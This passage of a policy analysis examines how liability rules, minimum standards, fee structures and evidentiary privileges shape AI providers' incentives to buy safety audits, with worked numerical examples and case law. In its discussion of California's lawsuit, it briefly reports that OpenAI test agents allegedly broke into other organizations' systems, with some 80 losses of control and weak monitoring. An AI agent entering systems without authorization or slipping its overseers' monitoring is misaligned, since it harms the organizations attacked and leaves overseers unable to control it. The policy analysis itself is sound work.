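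Tsoy examines a market in which one provider serves several competing deployers. The deployers bear all the losses from accidents, whether fines or damage to their reputation, and the provider bears none directly. Tsoy's reason for this is that the provider doesn't fully control how deployers train and use the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) similarly argues that even the provider of a closed model probably can't manage every risky modification, because it can't predict them all.

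Real providers bear some losses, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. The economic model omits those losses, which makes it a demanding test of rules that bind only deployers, because the provider will invest in safety only if deployers pay for it.

Tsoy's provider moves first:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over a fee for using the model.
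3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

When bargaining over the fee, each deployer compares using the model with doing without it. The deployer's gain from using it is the money the model saves, minus the cost of the accidents it will still cause and whatever the deployer spends on its own safety training. The fee gives the provider a share φ of this gain. A safer model causes fewer accidents, so the gain is larger and the provider can charge more.

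However, the provider has already spent the money by the time it bargains, so the deployers have no reason to reimburse it. It pays the whole cost of a safer model but receives only a share of the benefit, which leads it to invest too little. Economists call this a hold-up problem. But the provider collects its share from every deployer, while a deployer's own training protects only that deployer.

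Tsoy measures the provider's investment by n, the amount of safety training data, counted so that n = 1 means no investment. The provider chooses

n* = max(1, min(n_b, n_s)).

If deployers pay by subscription,

n_b = (mφρβbA / λ_p)^(1/(1 + ρβ)) and n_s = (mφρλ / λ_p)^(1/(1 − ρ)).

Here m is the number of deployers, ρ measures how well the provider's data transfers to their tasks, and β measures how quickly accidents decline with more data. A unit of data costs the provider λ_p and a deployer λ. The product bA, the penalty for avoidable accidents, is the profit each deployer would lose to them if nobody did any safety training.

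As an example, suppose there are 10 deployers, φ and ρ are 0.5, and β, λ and λ_p are 1. Then n_b is (2.5bA)^(2/3) and n_s is 6.25. The safety level in the last column combines the provider's work and the deployer's. All the figures come from applying Tsoy's formulas to these invented values.

| Accident penalty, bA | Provider's n | Each deployer's own investment | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
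| 0.2 | 1 (no investment) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 0 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 4.64 | 0 | 2.15 |
| 16 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 4 |

The provider starts investing once the penalty passes 0.4. At a penalty of 1, it spends 0.84 to raise n from 1 to 1.84, which cuts each deployer's accident losses from 1 to about 0.74. The ten deployers together save 2.63, and the provider collects half of that in fees. If it could collect all of the savings, it would raise n to 2.92. A subsidy covering half of the provider's safety costs would also raise n to 2.92.

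Once the penalty reaches 6.25, the provider stops at n = 6.25, however high the penalty goes. At that point the penalty is high enough that the deployers would train the model themselves if the provider didn't. The provider's work therefore saves them only the cost of that training, which doesn't depend on the penalty. Raising the penalty from 6.25 to 16 makes the products safer, but the deployers do all the additional work.

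If there are four or fewer deployers and the other values stay the same, the provider invests nothing, no matter how large the penalty on each deployer. Tsoy's result therefore gives little reason to expect a provider with only a few business customers to invest.

A per-token fee raises a deployer's cost of serving each customer, and Tsoy finds that the provider invests less in safety under such a fee than under a subscription. If the deployers' products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider stops at n = 4.13 with a per-token fee and at 6.25 with a subscription.

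Competition between deployers has the opposite effect on their own spending. A safer chatbot wins customers from rival agencies, which benefits the agency that deploys it but not the industry as a whole. With a penalty of 16 and the same moderately close substitutes, the deployers aim for a safety level of 4, while a level of 2 would maximize their combined profits. The higher level isn't necessarily too safe for the public, because industry profit leaves out harm to travelers that no company pays for.

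### Minimum standards in the same market

Tsoy also considers minimum standards, which allows a closer comparison with Laufer and colleagues. With a penalty of 1, the unregulated safety level is 1.36, so a standard of 1.2 for deployers changes nothing. At a standard of 2, the provider raises n from 1.84 to 4, which meets the standard without any contribution from deployers. At a standard of 3, the provider raises n to 6.25, and each deployer adds 0.5 to the safety level.

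The provider invests more because a deployer that has to spend heavily on compliance will pay less for the model. The provider still earns less than it would with no rule, because it collects only half of what it saves the deployers but pays the full cost of the extra training. In the Laufer example, by contrast, the provider's profit more than doubled under a downstream standard of 1.

In Tsoy's model, a compulsory standard for the provider never makes the final product less safe, but it may not make it safer. With a penalty of 16, the provider's n is 6.25 and the safety level is 4. If the law requires n to be at least 9, each deployer cuts its investment from 1.5 to 1, and the safety level stays at 4. Total spending on safety still falls from 20.25 to 18, because the provider's training serves ten deployers at once. Only a requirement above 16 would make the products safer.

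With a penalty of 1, the deployers do no safety training of their own, so they have none to cut. Requiring the provider to reach n = 4 then raises the safety level from 1.36 to 2. An upstream standard therefore improves safety most where deployers would otherwise do little. Tsoy warns that the provider may leave the market if the standard is too strict.

Tsoy describes this upstream rule as auditing the provider's model, but the audit in Tsoy's analysis only makes the provider obey the standard. It doesn't find faults the provider missed, so these numbers could understate the benefits of a good auditor.

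### Why only one of the models backfires

Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to the simplified quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of a direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The cost explanation is not very convincing, because Laufer and colleagues expect nearly the same proof to work when costs rise with the cube of the improvement, or faster. Competition could matter, since the deployers in their three-field example don't compete with one another. The companies in their model do bargain, but before the provider invests.

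That difference in timing looks like a promising explanation. If the companies settle the split in advance, the provider keeps its half even when it leaves all the safety work to the deployer. If they bargain afterward, a deployer facing a large compliance bill can insist on paying less.

Neither paper tests this, but the earlier example with one deployer can. The next table shows that example with the timing changed, and then with a fixed fee also replacing the revenue share. It assumes the companies have equal bargaining power and both get nothing if the talks fail. The last two rows are new calculations.

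| How the provider gets paid | With no rule | With a deployer standard of 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the revenue, agreed before it invests | Provider 0.25, final safety 0.50 | Provider 0, final safety 0.49 |
| A share of revenue, agreed after it invests | Provider 0.21, final safety 0.55 | Provider 0.16, final safety 0.49 |
| A fixed fee, agreed after it invests | Provider 0.25, final safety 0.75 | Provider 0.25, final safety 0.75 |

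When bargaining happens later, the provider cuts its investment by less, but the standard still backfires. It stops backfiring only when the provider charges a fixed fee, so timing alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

A deployer that shares its revenue must give the provider part of whatever its own safety work earns, so it does less of this work than would be best for the two companies together. A standard forces it to do more, and the provider profits from work it didn't pay for. If the deployer pays a fixed fee instead, it keeps everything its own safety work earns. The standard then can't increase the amount the companies divide, and the provider would only reduce its own fee by investing less.

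Tsoy's fees, whether charged by subscription or by token, also leave deployers with approximately the full benefit of their own safety work. If this explanation is right, the rules are more likely to backfire when a provider takes a percentage of a travel agency's sales than when the agency pays a monthly fee. A regulator could look at the contracts in an industry before deciding to bind only deployers. But the test uses one deployer and one set of invented numbers, so it can show that timing is not enough to prevent backfiring, but not how common backfiring would be in a real market.

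### Weak enforcement and harms outside the models

Both models assume that companies obey the standards. Tsoy assumes that audits have a fixed administrative cost and carry fines large enough to ensure this. Experience with New York City's Local Law 144, a downstream audit law, is less encouraging. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an outside auditor check the tools for bias. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and that only nineteen audits linked to it appeared in its first six months. Some employers may have been right that it didn't cover them, but these figures don't justify assuming full compliance.

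Weak enforcement could make backfiring either less likely or much worse. If the provider invests nothing, the deployer that has to reach 0.49 earns 0.0049 by complying and 0.0625 by ignoring the rule and stopping at 0.25. A provider that foresees this will keep investing, because its profit would fall to 0.125 if the deployer stopped there. But if the provider wrongly expects the deployer to comply, the product reaches only 0.25, half the safety level it would have had with no rule.

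The models also leave out catastrophic harm. Tsoy limits the analysis to smaller errors, such as bad advice about a booking, that become predictably rarer as training data grows. A downstream rule would not have affected the Hugging Face attack, since no deployer was involved. Even when a deployer is involved, it may go bankrupt long before paying for a catastrophe, so its expected losses would understate the harm.

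Nobody has fitted either model to data on real AI companies. The examples use values of 1 and 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy, not as estimates. Tsoy also assumes that the deployers are alike and that access to the model doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business. The assumption of a single provider may matter less, because in a proposed extension with several providers, competition lowers the fees but doesn't change safety investment.

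### When the provider would order an audit

In Tsoy's framework, the provider's return on an audit is the total amount the audit saves its deployers, multiplied by the provider's bargaining share, φ. This share replaces the developer's own share of the harm in the earlier calculation.

In the travel example, a $300,000 audit would certainly find a fault that costs each agency an expected $100,000 a year. The table below covers one year, with the provider receiving half of whatever it saves the agencies. In the last two rows, an agency could also block the fault on its own for $40,000.

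| Situation | Saving to the agencies | Extra fees for the provider | Would it buy the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agencies | $1 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Five agencies | $500,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Ten agencies that could each block the fault for $40,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | No |
| The same ten agencies, each with an expected loss of $1 million | $400,000 | $200,000 | No |

The last two rows show why heavier liability for deployers may not lead to an audit. Each agency would rather spend $40,000 to protect itself than risk the loss, so the audit saves it only $40,000, whether the expected loss is $100,000 or $1 million. Raising deployers' liability encourages the provider to buy an audit only while deployers have no cheaper way to protect themselves.

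In the last three rows, the provider turns down an audit that would save the agencies more than it costs. The ten agencies that can block the fault will spend a total of $400,000, when they could pay $30,000 each for the audit and save $100,000 overall. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem because the deployers would pay as a group, but negotiating their fees separately doesn't get the audit paid for. An industry association could solve it by collecting the money before the audit starts. Each agency would still be tempted to let the others pay, since the provider would fix the model for everyone.

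The effect of minimum standards for deployers is harder to predict. If the provider charges a fixed fee, a stricter standard makes it worthwhile for the provider to look for faults that deployers would otherwise have to find. If the provider takes an agreed share of deployers' revenue, a weak standard gives it a reason to skip an audit it would otherwise have bought and leave the search to them. Under a very strict standard, the provider might buy just enough auditing to keep deployers from giving up on the product.

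All of this assumes that deployers can tell when a model has become safer. An agency that sees no difference won't pay a higher fee, even if the audit has saved it $100,000, so the provider needs to show agencies credible results. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses could rely on shared assessments of this kind instead of each evaluating a frontier model alone. That would be especially useful to a small travel agency, which has neither the access nor the staff to evaluate a model itself.

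A provider might still prefer to make its system safer without making it easier to audit. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models these as separate choices. The provider decides how auditable its system is and how much to spend on preventing harm, and the deployer sees both decisions before adopting the system. After an accident, the regulator can act only if usable evidence exists, which is more likely when the system is easier to audit.

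When the law binds only deployers, the provider has less reason to fear that an audit report will be used as evidence against it, but deployers may have more. A travel agency could use a favorable report to show that it chose the model carefully. But if the report mentions the cancellation fault and the agency launches the chatbot anyway, its customers could use the report to help prove that the agency was negligent.

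## When the provider itself is liable

A provider that is legally liable for harm its model causes may buy more audits, assuming that it expects to pay damages, has the money to pay them, would pay less if it had an audit, and won't lose more in court because of the audit report than the audit saves. Even then, the provider may pass its new costs on to its customers.

### When liability changes only the fee

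Tsoy's main model puts all accident losses on deployers, but an appendix makes the provider liable too. The outcome depends on whether the law moves existing liability from deployers to the provider or creates liability that neither had before.

Suppose each of the ten travel agencies gains $500,000 a year from the model before accidents. Each agency's chatbot causes expected accident losses of $100,000 a year, and the agency splits the remaining gain equally with the provider.

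| Per agency, per year | Agency liable | Provider liable |
|---|---|---|
| Fee to the provider | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected accident payments | $100,000, by the agency | $100,000, by the provider |
| Agency's net gain | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Provider's net gain | $200,000 | $200,000 |

If the provider buys the $300,000 audit and removes the fault, the fee becomes $250,000 under either rule. The provider gains $50,000 per agency, or $500,000 in total, no matter who was liable. Tsoy finds more generally that splitting existing liability raises the fee but leaves safety investment and profits unchanged.

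In the appendix, accidents add a + b/N^β to a deployer's costs for each unit it sells, and a_p + b_p/N^β to the provider's. N is the safety level that the two companies reach together, and β measures how quickly accidents decline as N rises. Safety work can shrink the b terms but not the a terms (a also includes ordinary production costs). The incentive to invest in safety rises with

(1 − a − a_p − w) × (b + b_p),

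where w is the cost of running the model and 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. If the law takes a_p and b_p out of the deployers' a and b, neither bracket changes.

New liability makes the product less profitable, which shrinks the first bracket and discourages investment in safety. It also increases the losses that safety work can prevent, which enlarges the second bracket and encourages investment. The values in the next table are invented.

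| Provider's liability | First bracket | Second bracket | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.0120 |
| Half of b moved from deployers | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.0120 |
| New, mostly avoidable (a_p = 0.005, b_p = 0.010) | 0.595 | 0.030 | 0.0179 |
| New, mostly unavoidable (a_p = 0.040, b_p = 0.001) | 0.560 | 0.021 | 0.0118 |

Mostly avoidable liability strengthens the incentive by 49 percent, while mostly unavoidable liability weakens it by 2 percent. The negative effect has to stay small in this model because deployers stop using the AI model once a_p exceeds the cost saving it brings them, which Tsoy assumes is small. A heavy unavoidable liability would therefore be more likely to take the product off the market than to make it slightly less safe.

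The formulas also imply that new liability for the provider sometimes leads deployers, rather than the provider, to do the additional work. If deployers already do their own safety training, they do more of it, because the provider negotiates their safety work along with the fee.

A contract can move liability just as a law can, through an indemnity clause in which one company promises to cover another's losses. If the law holds the provider liable but each agency has agreed to reimburse it, the agency pays $100,000 more in claims and $100,000 less in fees. The incentive to buy an audit stays the same because the clause only moves a cost between two companies that already had to share it.

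This result holds only if the companies renegotiate the fee when expected losses change. If the provider sells at a fixed list price, it keeps the full $1 million saving from the audit when it is liable, and none of it when the agencies are. The result also fails when an agency can't afford to honor its indemnity, or when the victim has no contract with any of the companies. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI had no customer it could pass the cost to.

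### Whether the provider can expect to pay

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it is usually cheaper to administer because courts act only after an accident. Regulation has the advantage when companies couldn't pay for all the harm, or when they could escape a lawsuit because victims can't trace the cause or have each lost too little to sue. Shavell concludes that societies will often need both.

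AI providers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favors liability in this analysis, but harm is hard to trace to its source, which favors regulation. If the agencies' customers recovered only a quarter of their losses from a liable provider, the provider would expect to pay $250,000 of the $1 million expected loss, less than the price of the audit.

Liability also depends on the type of harm. In California, a careless company generally owes no damages in negligence to people who suffered only financial loss. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses near a large gas leak. The travelers who lost their refunds would probably do better to sue the agency that gave them the advice. In a very similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages to a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed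 about a refund. The customer had brought the claim against the airline, not the chatbot's developer.

#### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. If another company builds a provider's model into its own product, the provider can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component.

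The directive also makes such cases easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used professionally, and purely financial losses. A provider whose model gives dangerous medical advice therefore has a new reason to look for the fault, but the directive would not help the travelers or a company such as Hugging Face.

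They would have to rely on national law, such as negligence rules. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so in October.

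#### American law

The leading American ruling on AI as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. A provider is in the same position when its model runs inside another company's app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court considered either point.

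Plaintiffs have continued to use this theory. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. It also alleges negligent undertaking, meaning that a company took on a protective task and did it carelessly. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before California did so in November.

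The California Attorney General's suit over the Hugging Face attack, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than on negligence or product liability.

The unfair competition claim covers both OpenAI's allegedly misleading safety assurances and its agents' unauthorized entry into other organizations' systems. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing exposes the public to harm that outweighs the tests' social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says that OpenAI's public models include safeguards that the company deliberately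 removes or omits from experimental ones.

A suit like this partly solves Shavell's problem of companies that escape liability, because the state can seek penalties without finding each victim and proving what they lost. But the total is very uncertain, because the $2,500 penalty would apply to each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, and a court could count violations in different ways. If it counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control once against each entity, the total would be $400,000, but if it instead counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californians against each entity, the total would be $5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge had calculated them by counting misleading communications at $1,250 each.

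No American appeals court has settled whether a general-purpose model is a product, when the First Amendment protects its output, or how to divide fault between a provider and a deployer. A provider's lawyers can therefore warn that it may have to pay, but they can't give it a reliable probability to compare with the price of an audit.

### Harm larger than the provider's assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell shows that companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity, because they can't pay more than they have. They also have less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

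The effect depends on the form of liability. Take the earlier audit that costs $2 million and lowers the probability of a $10 billion accident from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. With H, Δp and C as before, W for the provider's assets, and p for the probability of an accident without the audit, the audit pays for itself when

strict liability: Δp × min(W, H) > C

negligence: p × min(W, H) > C.

Under strict liability, an audit lowers the damages a provider can expect to pay only to the extent that it reduces the risk of harm. Under negligence, the audit eliminates those expected damages entirely if a court would find the provider negligent without it and careful with it.

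| Provider's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Would it buy the $2 million audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $30 million | Yes, under both |
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | Only under negligence |
| $500 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million | No |

Shavell also finds that a negligence rule can give a company enough reason to be careful even when its assets are well below the possible harm, because taking care frees it from liability altogether. In the example, the audit pays for itself under negligence once the company's assets exceed $667 million, compared with $2 billion under strict liability.

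The advantage of a negligence rule shrinks if courts are unpredictable. If courts accepted the audit as proof of care only half the time, the provider with $1.5 billion would save $3 million instead of $4.5 million. It would still buy the audit, but it would not if the chance of acceptance were one in six or less.

Evidence of care has already helped one provider. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT produced a false story that he had embezzled money. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host hadn't shown negligence. The judge cited evidence of OpenAI's work to reduce errors and its warnings to users. A good third-party audit could serve the same purpose, though the evidence in this case didn't come from one.

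Evidence from an audit can help even in some strict liability cases. In California, a manufacturer can defend a product's design by proving that its benefits outweigh its risks, and an audit might show how large the risks were or whether a safer design was available.

No version of liability works well for the largest disasters. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI developers, cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If so, even a very rich provider would treat much of the possible harm as somebody else's loss. The nonprofits ask the court to order the developers to stop the alleged violations, a remedy that doesn't depend on the developers' ability to pay.

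Some plaintiffs also want to hold executives personally liable. The Florida Attorney General, for example, seeks to hold Altman liable for reckless conduct. No individual could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, but an executive who could lose their own fortune might approve an audit that the company's finances alone wouldn't justify.

### A report that plaintiffs can read

An audit report could prove that a provider knew about a fault, when without the audit it might have been able to say honestly that it didn't. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents, including a private audit report.

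Knowing about a danger can make a case much more expensive for the defendant. California allows punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. In the Ford Pinto litigation, the company's own crash tests helped prove it had known that the car's fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. Knowledge also matters in public nuisance cases. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a judgment against former sellers of lead paint, relying on evidence that they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

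The suits against OpenAI use the company's knowledge in the same way. The Florida Attorney General says OpenAI ignored internal and external safety warnings. California drew on OpenAI's disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and the company had admitted that it didn't monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important. The Associated Press reports that California also cites an OpenAI research report from November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The 61-page report on flaws in OpenAI's monitoring would be an obvious document for the state to request.

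A provider can try to keep a report secret by having its lawyers commission it. American courts protect some work that consultants do to help lawyers prepare for litigation, but they look at the report's real purpose. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach at the bank. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The retailer Target had more success in 2015 because it had run two investigations of its breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers.

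A provider can't easily keep an audit secret and also use it as proof of care. It generally can't show a court the favorable parts of a report and keep the rest confidential. If it shows the report to customers to win their business, it may also lose the legal protection that keeps the report confidential, which would make it easier for plaintiffs to get. The legally safest report is therefore a private one that helps engineers, even though a report shared with customers would do more for sales.

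Some American courts have recognized a separate privilege for honest self-criticism, but most have been reluctant to. In 1992, a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a cruise line's routine safety reviews, because companies already have strong reasons to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits. In 1996, a California appeals court rejected the privilege altogether because the state's legislature hadn't created it, so an AI provider in San Francisco can't count on it.

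### Evidence from environmental audits

American companies raised the same objection to environmental audits, in which they check whether their plants comply with pollution law. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) traces the difficulty to two incentive problems. The law has to give a company a reason both to look for violations and to correct those it finds, and a rule that solves one problem can make the other worse.

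Suppose, for example, that an AI model has a 30 percent chance of having a serious fault, which would cause $10 million of expected harm. A $300,000 audit would certainly find the fault, and fixing it would cost $6 million. The provider would expect to pay $4 million in damages if it didn't know about the fault, but $12 million if it knew and left the fault in place.

| Legal rule | Expected cost without an audit | Expected cost with an audit | Provider's choice |
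|---|---|---|---|
| Higher damages if it knew | $1.2 million | $2.1 million | No audit |
| Courts can't use the report | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | No audit |
| Higher damages if it knew or failed to look | $3.6 million | $2.1 million | Audit and repair |

Under the first rule, the provider would repair any fault an audit found, so it avoids paying for repairs by not buying an audit. Keeping the report out of court doesn't help, because the provider would then rather pay $4 million in damages than $6 million for the repair, and an audit that leads to no repair wastes money. The third rule works because the provider no longer saves money by not knowing about a fault.

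If the repair cost only $1 million, the provider would buy the audit under all three rules. Liability is therefore most likely to create demand for audits that look for faults that are cheap to fix, such as the bad advice about cancellations. It is more likely to deter providers from looking for faults that nobody knows how to fix, which may include some of the most dangerous tendencies of advanced AI models.

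Pfaff and Sanchirico similarly propose that fines depend on how hard a company looked for violations. They suggest that regulators, who often can't observe this directly, rely on how the violation came to light, whether the company disclosed it, and what it did to correct it.

States tried secrecy instead, starting with Oregon, which passed the first environmental audit privilege law in 1993. Roughly half of the states eventually adopted some form of privilege or immunity. Privilege keeps the report out of court, while immunity reduces or removes the penalty for violations that the company reports. The laws usually require the company to correct the violation promptly. In the example, this condition would restore the incentive to repair, but the audit would again cost the provider $2.1 million, so the provider still wouldn't do one.

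The evidence on these laws is fairly discouraging for supporters of privilege. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturing plants for *State Environmental Audit Laws and Policies* (1998) and found no clear sign that the laws led more plants to conduct audits. Other differences between the states could have hidden an effect, but a large one would probably have been visible.

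Immunity and inspections seem to matter more. *Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities reported their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under a policy that reduces penalties for doing so. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced enforcement or had immunity for the violations they disclosed. The study measured disclosure, so it can't show how many companies conducted audits but didn't report what they found.

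More disclosure doesn't necessarily mean much more safety. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations companies reported under the EPA's policy with those the agency found itself. The reported ones were mostly minor, such as missing paperwork. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford compared plants in Michigan that had audited their handling of hazardous waste with plants that hadn't, and found no significant long-term effect on compliance (*Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, 2011).

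A factory owner can usually look up the legal limit on an emission, and an inspector may come to measure it. Most faults in AI models have no comparable limit, and inspections of AI providers are rare. Privilege alone therefore seems unlikely to produce many AI audits, since it did little even where companies could be inspected.

### When not looking is negligent

A provider that avoids an audit so that it won't learn about safety problems still takes a legal risk, because negligence covers what a careful company should have known as well as what the defendant knew. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. By this test, a provider would be careless to refuse a $300,000 audit that would prevent $1 million of expected harm.

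A provider that doesn't look for safety problems gets little protection from the fact that other companies don't look either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs didn't carry radios. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI provider if audits were clearly worth their cost but few providers bought them.

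Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for ChatGPT user Allan Brooks, alleges that his harm was a foreseeable consequence of OpenAI's "intentional decision to curtail safety testing." If a court accepts that argument, cutting tests short would be evidence against a developer even without documents showing that it knew of the particular danger.

European product liability law is stricter still. In many EU countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a provider gains nothing under this defense by refusing to look for defects.

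In a negligence case, however, the plaintiff also has to prove that the missing audit would probably have prevented the harm. An audit of 200 conversations would probably have missed the refund fault in the earlier example, so the plaintiff has to convince the court that a careful provider would have bought the audit of 3,000 conversations.

The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of poor monitoring. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, and the Attorney General treats that delay as evidence. If the court agrees, a provider would have a strong reason to find faults in its monitoring before its victims do.

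## Laws and insurance terms that reward a voluntary audit

A provider has less reason to buy an audit if it doubts that a court will accept the audit as proof of care. A legislature can reduce that doubt by deciding in advance how much an audit will help a defendant. An insurer can also reward audits by charging audited companies less or refusing to cover unaudited ones.

### From evidence to immunity

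Legal credit ranges from very weak to very strong:

- Admissible evidence: the judge or jury may consider the audit and decides how much weight it deserves.
- Rebuttable presumption of care: the court assumes that the developer was careful unless the injured person brings evidence that it wasn't.
- Affirmative defense: a developer that proves it had the audit avoids liability even if it was careless, apart from any exceptions in the law.
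- Immunity: the injured person has no claim at all, so a court can dismiss the case early, which also saves legal fees.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance per year of causing an accident with $40 million in damages, and without an audit the developer would lose half of the resulting lawsuits. A $300,000 audit finds nothing to fix, so it can help only in court. Later, the developer's engineers discover a $100,000 repair that would lower the yearly chance of an accident from 5 to 3 percent. The chances of losing in court shown in this table are invented.

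| Legal credit | Chance of losing in court | Expected damages | Value of the audit | Damages saved by the later repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | $1 million | $0 | $400,000 |
| Admissible evidence | 40 percent | $800,000 | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 20 percent | $400,000 | $600,000 | $160,000 |
| Affirmative defense | 5 percent | $100,000 | $900,000 | $40,000 |
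| Immunity | 0 | $0 | $1 million | $0 |

Every credit stronger than admissible evidence is worth more to the developer than the audit costs, while admissibility alone is worth less. But a developer with an affirmative defense or immunity would skip the repair, even though the repair would prevent $800,000 of expected harm. With these numbers, only the presumption makes both the audit and the repair worth buying. Other numbers could give a different result, but the conflict between encouraging audits and encouraging repairs is general, because a credit rewards the audit by reducing the damages that give the developer a reason to keep improving its model.

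The value of the credit is p × D × (q₀ − q₁), where p is the probability of an accident, D is the damages the developer would pay, and q₀ and q₁ are its chances of losing in court without and with the audit. Even immunity is worth nothing if D is zero, as it is for a California provider that owes nothing in negligence for purely financial losses. Limited assets also cap D, so a company with $2 million in assets would value immunity at only $50,000 a year. Lawmakers who want to reward audits this way therefore need companies to be liable first. Under strict liability, however, a presumption of care is worthless because care is no defense.

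### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 began near the top of this scale and ended at the bottom. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, sponsored the bill.

| Version | Who would choose the verifiers | Legal credit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The state's attorney general | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | Rebuttable presumption of care, for developers only |
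| January 2026 | A new state commission | None listed |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | None |
| September 2026 (signed) | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Under the first version, private organizations would have certified AI models and applications, and the defense would have covered personal injury and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity," partly because it would have protected businesses that used a certified model as well as the model's developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have held either the company or the developer liable.

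The committee warned that such a law would give deployers a reason not to examine certified models, since ignorance would help them show that they had not caused harm intentionally. It also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients, and noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good industry standards. If so, the defense would have made the most difference when the certifier's standards were bad.

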